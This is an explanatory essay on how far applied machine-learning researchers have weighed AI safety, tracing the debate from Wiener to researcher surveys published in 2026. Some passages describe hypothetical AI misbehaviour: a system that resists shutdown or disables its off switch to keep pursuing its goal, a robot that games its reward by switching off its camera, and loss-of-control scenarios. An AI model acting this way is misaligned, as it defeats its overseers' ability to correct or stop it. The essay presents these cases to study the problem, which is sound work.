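# Have applied machine-learning researchers adequately considered the safety risks of their systems?

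## What is the charge, and what would answer it?

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which a system gets better at a task through experience, instead of following steps a programmer wrote out. Translation software, image recognition, chatbots and agents that write computer code all depend on it. Applied machine-learning researchers are the people in universities and companies who design, train or deploy such systems, as opposed to those who mainly study safety or theory. Critics, including some of the most senior people in the field, have long said that applied researchers give too little thought to how their systems could cause serious harm.

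The complaint is that AI researchers treat making systems capable as their main subject and keeping them safe as a side speciality, whereas civil engineers have no separate subject of bridges that don't fall down, because staying up is part of what they mean by a bridge. People usually credit this comparison to Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the field's standard textbook, though his published writing makes the point with nuclear fusion instead of bridges. In *Of Myths and Moonshine*, Russell (2014) called the fit between a machine's aims and human values an intrinsic part of AI, as containment is of fusion research. He used the fusion comparison again in the slides of *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence*, adding that this "isn't 'Ethics of AI', it's common sense".

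The charge is that researchers define their goal as more intelligence and leave others to ask what that intelligence will be used to pursue. The slides of Russell's *AI: The Story So Far* trace this to an assumption that AI shares with economics, statistics and control theory, that the objective comes from outside and the discipline's job is to achieve it. Bridge designers, by contrast, treat the loads a bridge must carry as part of their own work.

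The comparison with civil engineering is a little unfair to AI. Bridges do fall down, as the Interstate 35 bridge in Minneapolis did in 2007, and civil engineering has its own safety specialists. Kloeppel's *A civil engineer reflects on the I-35 bridge collapse and its aftermath* is an interview with one of them, Robert Dodds, the head of a civil engineering department, who studies the safety of bridges, pipelines and aircraft as they age and crack. But civil engineering does not have a large body of designers who think considering the loads is optional. Russell also told the unSILOed Podcast that bridges don't think or take part in a democracy, as some AI systems may be starting to do, so a builder of AI has more to consider than a builder of bridges.

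### Two claims in one comparison

The bridge remark is persuasive partly because it combines two claims. The first is that the people who build AI systems have not considered the risks. The second is that AI has no safety theory comparable to the one civil engineers use to calculate, before construction, how much load a bridge will bear. Such a theory would provide principles from which one can derive, before building a system, the conditions under which it will behave safely. According to the second claim, even conscientious engineering is not enough without one.

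Both claims appear in GiveWell's *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014), notes from a talk the charity evaluator held with Russell while looking into the social effects of AI. The notes record limited serious discussion of risk among AI researchers, and they name the lack of a technical framework as the main obstacle to research on it. According to the notes, researchers avoided the subject partly because they saw no rigorous way to study it. It is hard to fault a scientist for not working on a question that nobody knows how to work on. But the notes also give less flattering reasons: the topic had a reputation as science fiction, experts heard talk of danger as an attack on their field, and long-term questions took time away from current projects.

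Either claim can be true without the other. One example, which Russell used in Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015), is air traffic control. To prove that a control program will never let two aircraft collide, an engineer writes a deliberately cautious mathematical description of how aircraft can move, such as an upper limit on their acceleration. Any theorem that holds for the description also holds for real aircraft, as long as they stay within those limits. If a contractor delivers the program without attempting the proof, it has neglected an available method, so the first claim is true of that contractor and the second does not apply.

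In the opposite case, a careful team trains a system to recognise an object in photographs, but the object has the same kind of background in every training picture. The system may learn to recognise the background instead of the object, since either one earns a good score, and it will fail when the object appears somewhere else. The team worries about errors, so it tests the system on thousands of pictures kept back from training, and gets excellent results. If those pictures come from the same source as the training pictures, they have the same backgrounds, and the test cannot reveal the fault. More conscientiousness might help, since somebody might think to vary the backgrounds, but the team has no principle for deciding which of countless possible shortcuts to look for. The second claim therefore still applies, even though the team considered the risk.

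People hold the second claim in stronger and weaker versions. In an essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, Russell argued that the standard way of building AI will become untenable in real applications because people cannot specify objectives completely and correctly. He went further in his talk *AI: What If We Succeed?*, saying that if AI systems are going to exceed human abilities and people are to stay in control, the only option is provably beneficial systems with formal mathematical guarantees. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner and one of the founders of modern machine learning, told 80,000 Hours (2026), a careers organisation that runs a podcast, that frontier development is on a dangerously shaky path. He proposed a different kind of design built around honesty and uncertainty. One can accept that present methods are shaky without accepting that only proof is enough.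 There is also a long-running argument over which theory, if any, has to come first.

Russell and Bengio are experts, but they are also advocates, and each has a research programme that looks more necessary if the charge is true. Russell's account of his colleagues is testimony based on long acquaintance, not a measurement.

### Why the builders cannot read off what a model will do

The second claim would be odd if AI systems were ordinary programs, in which a person has written each rule. If a program is meant to sound an alarm when pressure passes a limit, a line of its code contains that limit. An inspector can find the line, check the number and work out what the program will do at any pressure. This may be laborious for a large program, but the inspector still has written rules to reason from.

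A learning system also has a program text, but the text does not spell out how the system will behave. Programmers write a general-purpose formula with a great many adjustable numbers (the parameters), a measure of success, and a procedure that adjusts the numbers to improve that measure. The procedure then runs over data or practice attempts until the results are good. The result is a very long list of numbers that no programmer chose, and no single number means "stop at the red light".

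Google DeepMind's Atari-playing program, DQN, is one example. As Quanta Magazine described it, DQN received the contents of the screen and the goal of raising the score, with no built-in knowledge of aliens, bullets, left or right. Within hours it played better than people. Its makers could explain every line of the training procedure, but they still had to watch it play to find out what it would do. A much older program had already disproved the idea that a machine can do only what its programmer tells it. Russell (2017), in *Defining Intelligence*, recalled Arthur Samuel's checkers program of the late 1950s, which improved by playing against itself until it was better at the game than Samuel was.

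Two things can go wrong. The first is that designers leave something out of the measure of success, and the system sacrifices it. More exactly, Russell said that if a goal omits some elements of human values, the best policy for reaching it often pushes those elements to extreme values. His example in the Quanta Magazine interview is a household robot that finds the fridge empty and the children hungry, and cooks the cat.

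The second is that the measure is fine but the system has learned something else that happens to score well, as with the photographs. A little notation shows why. Write $f_\theta(x)$ for the output of the model on input $x$ when its parameters are $\theta$, and $y$ for the right answer. In the simplest case, training looks for parameters that make the average error

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

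small over $n$ examples, where $\ell$ is the penalty for a wrong answer. Nothing in that sum refers to any input outside the $n$ examples. Many different settings of $\theta$ can make it equally small and then disagree about everything else. In practice trained models often do sensible things on new inputs, or nobody would use them. But that is an observation about past models, and it gives no assurance about the next one in conditions its builders did not try. (Specialists call a difference between the conditions of training or testing and the conditions of use "distribution shift".)

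### Who is accused, and of overlooking what

"Applied researchers" covers people with quite different jobs. Academics publish methods but may never see a product that uses one, and a thoughtful paragraph about risks may be most of what they can contribute. Product engineers fit models into services such as loan decisions or medical software. They know the setting well but understand the model poorly, often because another company trained it. The staff of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, work most closely with the systems that most worry critics, and they also have the strongest commercial reasons to keep building them. A finding about one of these groups does not carry over to the others. For example, we can infer little about what a frontier developer does before a release from how often academic papers mention harm.

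Public silence is also weak evidence of what people think in private. Russell said in 2017 that AI companies preferred not to talk about risk because they did not want people to associate their brand with Terminator robots. An outsider could not have told whether such a company had considered the risks at length or not at all.

The risks also differ. An accident is harm that nobody intended from a system in ordinary use, like the robot and the cat. Misuse is harm that people do with a system that works as designed. Loss of control means that a system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot stop or correct it. Russell set out the usual argument for taking loss of control seriously in his slides. A system is more likely to achieve almost any goal if it stays in operation and acquires resources, so a capable system with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to resist being switched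 off, even if it is neither malicious nor conscious.

A precaution against one kind of risk may do nothing about another. Alignment, which means getting a system to pursue what its developers or users intend, reduces accidents and loss of control, but a system perfectly aligned with its user would still help a poisoner. Russell noted that AI shares this misuse problem with synthetic biology and nuclear fission, and that it calls for security and regulation. Developers' incentives also vary by risk. Russell expected a large economic reward for getting household robots right, since one or two incidents of a robot cooking a cat would ruin the market. Developers therefore have good reason to think about frequent, visible accidents. The charge of neglect is more plausible for harms that are rare, delayed, or borne by people who are not customers.

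### Four tests of "adequately"

Whether researchers have considered the risks "adequately" breaks down into four questions on which there can be evidence. Do researchers know the arguments for expecting serious harm? Are they concerned? Does their work change? Do the precautions hold once people use the system? Engineers in older fields know about gaps between knowledge and practice. The civil engineer David Blockley told the magazine Civil Engineering (2021) about a book he had written on the gaps between what engineers know, what they do and why things go wrong.

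A researcher can understand an argument without accepting it. One who can state the case for loss of control and say where it fails has considered the risk, even if others disagree with the conclusion. Russell likes to cite Ernest Rutherford, who understood the atom as well as anyone alive and in September 1933 dismissed the idea of drawing power from it. Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction the next day. The story is weak evidence that experts' dismissals are unreliable, since we remember Rutherford's because it was wrong, and Russell admits to asking himself whether he is the one making a mistake. People can also worry about a risk without understanding it. They may fear the conscious, hateful robots of films, which Russell calls a completely misleading picture of the danger, so a survey showing that many researchers are worried cannot settle whether they understand the risk.

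Researchers can also be concerned about a danger without changing their work. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that machines able to design better machines would soon leave people far behind. According to Russell, researchers read this, agree that it sounds right, and "then they just go back to work". A researcher may sincerely believe that the danger is real and also think that it is decades away, that a colleague is handling it, or that a rival will build the system anyway. People responsible for bridges can also know of a danger and not act. An interview in *Informed Infrastructure* about the book *Too Big to Fall* contrasts two cases. In New York a deputy commissioner, Sam Schwartz, saw that the Williamsburg Bridge was close to collapse and fought the administration until the city rehabilitated it. Minnesota officials had engineering reports in the early 2000s and did not act.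 Officials in both places knew of the danger, but in New York one of them had some authority and insisted on acting.

Finally, researchers can change their work in good faith and their precautions can still fail, because they guessed wrong about how the system would behave. An off switch is an obvious precaution, but Russell pointed out that a robot with a fixed objective has an incentive to disable it, since the robot cannot achieve the objective once it is off. He proposed leaving the robot uncertain about what people want, so that it has a reason to let them intervene.

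The first three tests bear on the claim about conduct. The fourth bears on both claims, so failures there are hard to interpret. A safeguard may break because its builders were careless, or it may break even though they did everything anyone knew how to do. Only the second case supports the claim that theory is missing. To tell the two apart, one has to ask what the best available practice was and whether the builders followed it.

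A clean safety record is also hard to interpret, because it may reflect how little a system was able to affect. Russell thought it would be relatively easy to prove that DQN could never change its goal of raising the score. DQN could not, for example, tamper with the console to alter the score directly, because it acted only inside the game and had no robot arm. Such a proof gets harder as a system gains more reach into the world, and a builder who extends that reach cannot assume the earlier record still applies.

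## How did AI researchers treat safety up to 2023?

People in computing published warnings about AI safety, and even a few algorithms, long before 2023, and one of the best-known sceptics of the 2010s had written one of those early papers. Still, there is a good deal of truth in the popular account that researchers neglected safety for decades and started paying attention in 2023, when chatbots had become good enough to alarm them. For most of the history of AI, a lack of interest in safety would have been understandable, because systems could do so little in the world.

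### Early warnings

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), set out much of the modern worry about AI in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in Science in 1960. He argued against the view that people must always remain in control of the machines they make. As evidence, he cited checkers programs like Samuel's, which could beat their programmers after only 10 to 20 hours of training. Wiener thought people might eventually understand everything such a machine did, but perhaps long after it had acted, and an operator who cannot keep up with a machine does not know when to turn it off.

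Wiener also worried that machines would be given the wrong objectives. If the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum productivity, he may go bankrupt from unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. A machine that learns to fight a nuclear war cannot practise on real ones, so its makers would have to train it on a war game. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country actually wants, the machine may win on points while sacrificing national survival. Wiener wrote that if a machine is too fast to interrupt, we had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". Russell makes the same argument with his example of a household robot that cooks the cat. The only remedy Wiener offered was that understanding should keep pace with performance.

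I. J. Good's argument about machines that design better machines came soon afterwards. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1966), which other writers usually date to 1965, called such a machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. The whole safety problem lies in that proviso, but Good did not dwell on it. His section headings cover meaning, memory and information retrieval, but not docility. He also opened by claiming that the survival of man depends on building such a machine early, so he was urging haste in one of the most famous early statements of the danger. Engineers had a chance to hear these ideas, since Good traced the paper partly to a talk in the AI sessions of an engineering society's meeting in January 1963, in a footnote reproduced in *Good 1964*, a post on the blog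 flyingpenguin.

### A call to arms in 1994

Wiener and Good warned about the future, while Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni, two computer scientists at the University of Washington, proposed an algorithm. *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) is named after Isaac Asimov's fictional rule that a robot may not injure a human being. They argued that researchers needed a credible and computationally practical way to make agents avoid harm before releasing them into the real world. They gave everyday examples, such as a robot that fills a pothole as instructed but leaves the steamroller in the middle of a busy highway, and a software agent that frees up disk space by deleting irreplaceable files that nobody has backed up.

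They worked on planners, which were then a standard way to build an agent. A planner starts with a description of the world, a goal, and a list of actions with their effects, and it searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. Weld and Etzioni added two kinds of constraint. The stronger, "dont-disturb", tells the agent never to make a given condition false. If $W_0$ describes the world at the start and $W_j$ describes it after step $j$ of an $n$-step plan, the plan satisfies dont-disturb$(C)$ when

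$$\text{if } W_0 \models C\sigma \text{ then } W_j \models C\sigma, \quad \text{for every } j = 1,\dots,n \text{ and every } \sigma,$$

where $\sigma$ fills in the variables of $C$ with particular objects and $\models$ means that the description on the left implies the statement on the right. The agent has to avoid creating new violations, but it need not repair old ones. This means that no set of dont-disturb constraints can contradict itself, because an agent that changes nothing satisfies all of them.

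In the disk example, $C$ might be "this item is either on backup tape or still a file on the disk". The planner considers deleting a paper and finds that the deletion would make $C$ false unless the paper is on tape. It then has up to four options:

- ignore the threat, if the harmful effect was already true at the start;
- prevent the effect, if it happens only under some condition that the agent can make false;
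- make the effect harmless by another route;
- give up the action and look for another way to the goal.

Here only the last two are available, so the agent either copies the paper to tape before deleting it or leaves it alone. If it can't find a safe plan, it refuses the order.

The weaker constraint, "restore", requires the agent to tidy up by the time it finishes, for instance by recompressing any files it had to decompress. Direct orders override "restore" but not "dont-disturb". The safety check takes little computation, since the work for each new action grows only with the number of the action's effects multiplied by the length of the constraint. However, ruling out actions can lengthen the search for a plan.

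This approach relies on assumptions that are hard to meet. The agent needs complete and correct knowledge of the starting state, nothing else in the world may change, and every action must have fully predictable effects. Someone also has to write down what counts as harm. Weld and Etzioni did not claim to have found the right approach, and they closed with a list of open questions. They thought the most important was how to drop the assumptions of a static world and complete information.

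Some work followed, but not much. *Revisiting Asimov's First Law* (Pynadath and Tambe, 2001) responded explicitly to Weld and Etzioni's call seven years later, at a workshop on software agents. In 2016 researchers still listed avoiding harmful side effects as an open problem, which suggests that the field had not taken up the call. Neglect is only part of the explanation. Weld and Etzioni's method works by inspecting a written list of each action's effects, and the learning systems that came to dominate AI have no such list. Researchers would therefore have had to start again on much of the problem even if they had followed Weld and Etzioni faithfully.

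### What leading researchers said from 2008 to 2013

In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft convened a panel on the long-term future of AI. He was then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the main American scholarly society for the field. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including Etzioni, Tambe and Andrew Ng, who later became one of the best-known teachers of machine learning. According to AAAI's *Report from the Panel Chairs*, the society wanted the panel to address the "myths and potential realities" behind anxieties about AI.

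*AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009), the chairs' interim report, described overall scepticism among the panellists about an intelligence explosion and large-scale loss of control. One subgroup suggested outreach to tell people that these radical outcomes were unlikely. The panellists still saw value in more research on understanding and verifying how complex systems behave, to reduce surprises. Another subgroup, on nearer-term problems, recommended work on malicious uses, such as malware that learns, before there was any evidence of it.

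By 2009 a group of leading researchers had discussed loss of control and mostly rejected it as a concern. It is hard to judge how well they considered it, because Horvitz and Selman reported that the scientists were comfortable but gave little of their reasoning. They did compare the meeting with the 1975 gathering at Asilomar, where molecular biologists met to deal with the hazards of recombinant DNA. The biologists faced fast developments and had just been through a moratorium on their research, whereas AI researchers openly called their own progress somewhat disappointing.

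Alexander Kruel, a member of the online forum LessWrong, collected less guarded opinions. He emailed researchers a few questions about when human-level AI would arrive, whether it could improve itself rapidly and how likely it was to cause human extinction. The series ran from 2011 to 2013, according to *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series* (Gyrodiot, 2020). The forum's index, *Interview series on risks from AI*, lists 36 interviewees, most of them AI researchers.

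AI researchers gave widely varying answers when asked about the risks. Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of the field, put the chance of extinction from badly designed AI this century at 0.01%, but he thought awareness of the risks was too low and wanted safety work to proceed alongside work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can reason across a wide range of domains. David Plaisted was surprised that people were not more concerned, but said he was not worried himself because the problems of AI seemed so difficult. Peter Bentley saw no danger from clever AI, only from stupid AI that kills people by accident. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, saw much greater danger. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, quotes his estimate of the chance of human extinction within a year of something like human-level AI: "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%."

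These interviews can't be used to estimate what proportion of researchers held each view, because Kruel chose whom to write to, some never replied, and he changed the questions between rounds. The large surveys that began in 2016 are a much better guide to that. But the interviews do record researchers' reasons. Those who were unworried often said that the technology still had a long way to go, as Plaisted, Bentley and Hector Levesque did.

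Researchers' calm had rested on slow progress, and it weakened within a few years as progress sped up. In *Intelligence Explosion*, the slides of a later talk, Bart Selman, the AAAI panel's other chair, recalled that the panel had seen "no high urgency for immediate action". He reported that five years later a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently, mainly because machine perception had finally started to work after more than 50 years. The researchers had changed their minds mostly because AI had become more capable, and much less because of any new argument about danger. Selman added that they had no consensus on what to do about it.

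### Overpopulation on Mars

In 2015, Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, said that he did not work on preventing evil AI for the same reason that he did not worry about overpopulation on Mars. He was arguing that it was too early to do much useful work on the problem, just as nobody can do much about crowding on Mars before anyone has set foot there.

The fact that capable AI is far away is, by itself, a weak reason to delay safety research. If capable AI is $T$ years away and the necessary safety research takes $S$ years, researchers can safely wait only $T - S$ years, and if $S$ is larger than $T$ they are already late. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) made this argument before Ng spoke. It predicted that human-level AI would arrive later than most AI scientists expected, but argued that research should begin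 anyway because the research and coordination would take several decades. Ng's doubt about whether early work can be useful is a stronger objection. Researchers who study a technology before it exists may study the wrong one, as Weld and Etzioni partly did.

Etzioni, by now chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, tried to settle the matter with a poll. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reports that in March 2016 AAAI sent an anonymous question on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, a title the society gives for sustained contributions to the field. He quoted the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and asked when we would achieve it. Of the 80 fellows who answered (41%), none chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% more than 25 years and 25% never. Etzioni described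 more than 25 years as beyond the foreseeable horizon and concluded that few experts thought AI a threat to humanity.

Stuart Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied in MIT Technology Review with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that Etzioni's poll had not asked whether AI was a threat. Russell had himself answered "more than 25 years" and was surprised to be counted as unworried. They wrote that Etzioni could as easily have reported that 75% of the fellows thought superintelligence was inevitable. They contrasted the poll with Bostrom's survey of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, in which more than half of those who answered gave at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out badly or catastrophically.

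I think Dafoe and Russell's logic was clearly stronger. I would treat their own figure with caution, though, because only 29 of the 100 researchers answered Bostrom's survey, and those who find the subject interesting may well be more likely to reply. Etzioni conceded little of substance in his response. He apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who had likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, and said that time would tell.

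### Safety as ordinary machine learning

A better answer to Ng was to find some useful work and start doing it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four co-authors, from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, described safety as a set of research problems about accidents, which people could study by experimenting with existing systems. It used an office cleaning robot to illustrate five problems.

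- Negative side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because the quickest route to the dirt goes through it. The designer could add a penalty for broken vases, but cannot list everything else in the office that the robot should leave alone.
- Reward hacking, which means scoring well on the measure without doing what the measure was for: if the robot earns its reward for seeing no mess, it can switch off its camera.
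- Scalable oversight: the owner knows good cleaning on close inspection, but has no time to inspect every room. The robot has to learn from cheaper signals and occasional questions, for example to throw away sweet wrappers and keep a dropped phone.
- Safe exploration: a robot that learns by trying things may usefully try new ways of mopping, but it should not try putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
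- Distribution shift: habits that the robot learned in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor, and ideally it would notice that it is somewhere unfamiliar.

The vase is Weld and Etzioni's steamroller again, 22 years on, except that this robot learns and has no list of effects to check.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (Amodei et al., 2016) mostly left out superintelligence. This made safety research respectable, because researchers who thought Bostrom's scenarios absurd could still work on reward hacking. It also meant that researchers could work on "safety" without taking any view on loss of control. The paper's list of open problems set out a research programme, but it was also an admission by people at the leading laboratories that they did not know how to make a cleaning robot reliably safe.

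### Counting the AGI projects

Two surveys found that most projects trying to build AGI were not active on safety. For *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (2017), Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, searched 11 technical surveys, eight years of the field's journal, seven years of its conference proceedings, two online lists and the web. He found 45 projects in 30 countries. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) widened the search to a database of companies, the code-sharing site GitHub and readers' suggestions. It found 72 active projects in 37 countries, some of which openly dismissed safety.

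Fitzgerald and colleagues classed a project as engaged if it tried to make its AGI safe or said it supported other people's safety work, and as not engaged if it dismissed the concern or had no publicly stated safety activity. This rule can err in both directions. A company that never mentions its safety team counts as not engaged, while one that has no team but includes a sentence supporting safety work on its website counts as engaged.

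A bigger problem is that the count gives every project the same weight. The largest projects had over 100 times the staff of the smallest, and many of the 72 were small companies or academic projects modelling the mind that were unlikely to build anything dangerous. Most of the projects said nothing about safety, but the groups most likely to build powerful AI had noticed the problem by 2020. OpenAI and DeepMind, two of the four largest, both employed safety researchers by then, though a safety team may be a small part of a company. Academic projects did worst in both counts, which is evidence against the idea that profit alone explains neglect, since academics had less profit to protect.

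### The public turn in 2023

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Yann LeCun for work on the neural networks behind modern AI, left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. He told the New York Times that he had thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. Bengio also began to warn publicly about the risks, and has since written about his own earlier inattention to them. In his *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, he argued that superhuman abilities might arrive within a few years, though possibly in decades, and that even a small probability of a large enough disaster deserves attention.

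"Awakening" fairly describes what happened to these two men, with some qualifications. Both had signed an open letter in January 2015 that called for research on keeping AI robust and beneficial, so the subject was not new to them. Like the researchers Selman described, Hinton mainly revised his estimate of the date. LeCun also signed the 2015 letter but had no similar awakening. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) still cites him as believing that the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe is effectively zero.

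On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority on the level of pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. Its brevity presumably helped, because people who disagreed about the probability, the mechanism and the remedy could all sign it. After 2023 no signatory could easily claim not to have heard of the risk. But the statement contained no commitments, and the companies whose leaders signed it went on training more powerful models.

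## How worried do researchers say they are?

The signatories of the 2023 statement on extinction were prominent people who chose to sign, so they are a poor guide to how the average researcher feels. Surveys are a better guide, but the two largest seem to conflict sharply. In one, about half of the researchers who answered put the chance of human extinction or something similarly bad at 10% or more. In the other, only about 3% named existential risk as their biggest worry about AI.

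### Half say at least 10%

Since 2016, Katja Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, have run four rounds of a survey with nearly the same questions. They invite researchers who have published at leading venues, using two venues in the early rounds and five conferences and a journal since 2023. They collected answers for the fourth round in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio, Grace's team sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 answers, a response rate of 10%. They then removed the people they had invited by mistake, which left 1,580.

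The question that gets the most attention is how likely future advances in AI are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10%. The mean was higher, at 18.3%, because a minority gave very large numbers. Grace's team also asked two variants of the question. Of the 1,489 people who answered one of the three versions, 51% gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

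Worry probably increased only a little between 2023 and 2024. The median answer doubled from 5% to 10%, but the mean hardly moved. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which used the same question, gives the 2023 mean as 16.2%. The median can jump like this because people tend to answer in round numbers, and few of them write 7%. About 759 people in the pooled 2024 answers gave 10% or more. If only 15 or so of them had written 5% instead, the pooled median would have dropped below 10%.

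The table compares the four rounds. The medians for the first three come from AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace's October 2025 account of the survey's methods. The 2024 median and the dates come from Portfolio. "High-level machine intelligence" means machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people.

| Round | Researchers | Median chance of an outcome like extinction | Even chance of high-level machine intelligence by |
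|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 5% | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 5% or 10%, depending on the question | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 5% or 10%, depending on the question | 2047 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% on the general question | 2042 |

Between 2016 and 2023, researchers' expected date moved 14 years earlier, while their typical estimate of the danger barely changed. Hinton became alarmed when he revised his dates, but the average researcher doesn't seem to have become much more alarmed. These answers are consistent because the general question sets no deadline, so someone can believe that a 5% danger is now much nearer and still estimate it at 5%.

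### Three per cent name extinction first

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey by a team who study science and technology at University College London (UCL). They doubted that asking for forecasts was a good way to learn researchers' views. They collected 43,325 papers from an online archive where researchers post their work, often before peer review. In the summer of 2024 they wrote to 99,516 of the papers' authors, chosen at random. They analysed 4,260 completed surveys.

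About 87% of their respondents thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, and 9% thought that the risks were greater. The survey also asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and 3,718 people replied. O'Donovan and colleagues sorted these replies by hand after trying software that proved unhelpful. One researcher read a tenth of the replies and drew up 65 categories, which the team discussed and refined into 51. The team then assigned each reply to up to three categories.

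No single worry dominated. The most common were malicious use (10.6%), incorrect or inappropriate use (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Fewer researchers worried about alignment and control (4.0%) or existential risk (3.4%). Another 3.8% worried that nobody can see how the models reason. One of these researchers explicitly made the second claim of the bridge comparison: "We still lack a strong theoretical framework for what happens inside an AI."

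The 3% figure depends partly on how finely the team divided the replies. They put "AGI is approaching but we are not ready in terms of safety" under safety (1.6%), and had separate categories for advanced AI (2.0%) and disempowerment (1.0%). Together with existential risk and alignment, these add up to 12.0%. That is an upper limit on worries about powerful AI, because one reply could fall into several categories, and some people who mentioned advanced AI simply found it interesting. These worries may still be about as common as worries about malicious use, the largest single category. Some of the people who named malicious use may also have had mass deaths in mind, but most of the researchers were thinking about something else.

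### A probability and a worry are different things

Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance of catastrophe at some unknown date, and is certain that AI is spreading false news today, may well name false news as their main worry. Respondents to the open question were asked for only one worry, so the results count those who put extinction first but not those who would have put it second or fifth. Asking for a probability has the opposite fault, because people have to put a number on a possibility they might never have raised themselves.

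The best evidence that the two surveys are compatible comes from the AI Impacts survey, in which Grace's team also asked researchers how concerned they were about various scenarios over the next thirty years. Portfolio reported that 83% saw substantial or extreme cause for concern in AI making it easier to spread false information, and 77% in the large-scale manipulation of public opinion. Between 69% and 72% were this concerned about dangerous groups obtaining powerful tools such as engineered viruses, about authoritarian control and about growing inequality. Only 46% were this concerned about a powerful AI with badly set goals. So the survey with the 10% median also found that more researchers worried about misinformation than about a rogue AI, which is roughly the order that O'Donovan's team found.

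A smaller study shows a similar pattern. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts, including policy advisers as well as researchers, judged that 18 of 24 risks each had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. A catastrophe meant at least a million deaths or 100 billion dollars in losses, a much lower bar than extinction. But the experts' choices of their top three concerns varied widely. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, the most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks, got 26.8%.

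Researchers have to be asked directly about extinction to find out whether they regard it as a real possibility, since a person can take a danger seriously without ranking it first. But the concerns they raise unprompted are probably a better guide to what they think about at work. Judging by those concerns, relatively few researchers spend their working time thinking about loss of control.

### How much depends on the wording

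Researchers' probabilities shift with details of the question that shouldn't matter. Grace's team randomly gave each person one of three versions of the extinction question. The general version covers any cause involving AI, the second covers only people's inability to control advanced AI, and the third covers only the next 100 years. The general version includes everything covered by the other two, so nobody can consistently give either of them a higher probability. Yet in 2023 the median answer was 5% for the general version and 10% for one of the narrower ones. Different people answered each version, so no individual was necessarily inconsistent, but the general version's median should still have been at least as high as the others. Perhaps extra detail makes a disaster easier to imagine. The gap is also as large as the rise in the median between 2023 and 2024, which is another reason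 not to make much of that rise.

Researchers' answers also depend on the format of the question. In another question, they divided 100% among five possible long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* reports a mean of 9% for the worst outcome, compared with 16.2% when researchers considered extinction or disempowerment on its own. Their forecast dates are no more stable. In the 2024 round, they gave an even chance of machines outperforming people at every task by 2042, but an even chance of machines being able to take over every occupation only by 2098. Grace's team found the 56-year gap hard to explain.

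Karger and colleagues (2023), whom AI Impacts cites against its own results, found the largest effect of wording. They gave people examples of rare events, such as a one in 300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and then asked for answers in the form "1 in X". Estimates of the chance of extinction fell by nearly six orders of magnitude. If the same applied to AI researchers, a typical answer of 5% might mean something closer to one in ten million. Grace replied that someone who thought the chance was tiny but wanted to write a whole number would write 0% or 1%, and that she knew of no replication of the effect. She added that researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher numbers. Her first point is persuasive, but it rules out only one way the numbers could be wrong. The 5% and 10% figures are still more like rough expressions of "this could well happen"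 than measurements.

It is also unclear what outcomes researchers have in mind. The survey question covers both extinction and permanent disempowerment, in which people survive, but Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* described the headlines of January 2024 as variations on a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. Grace concedes that literal extinction may account for only a small share of the probability, since some respondents wrote about other outcomes in open-ended comments.

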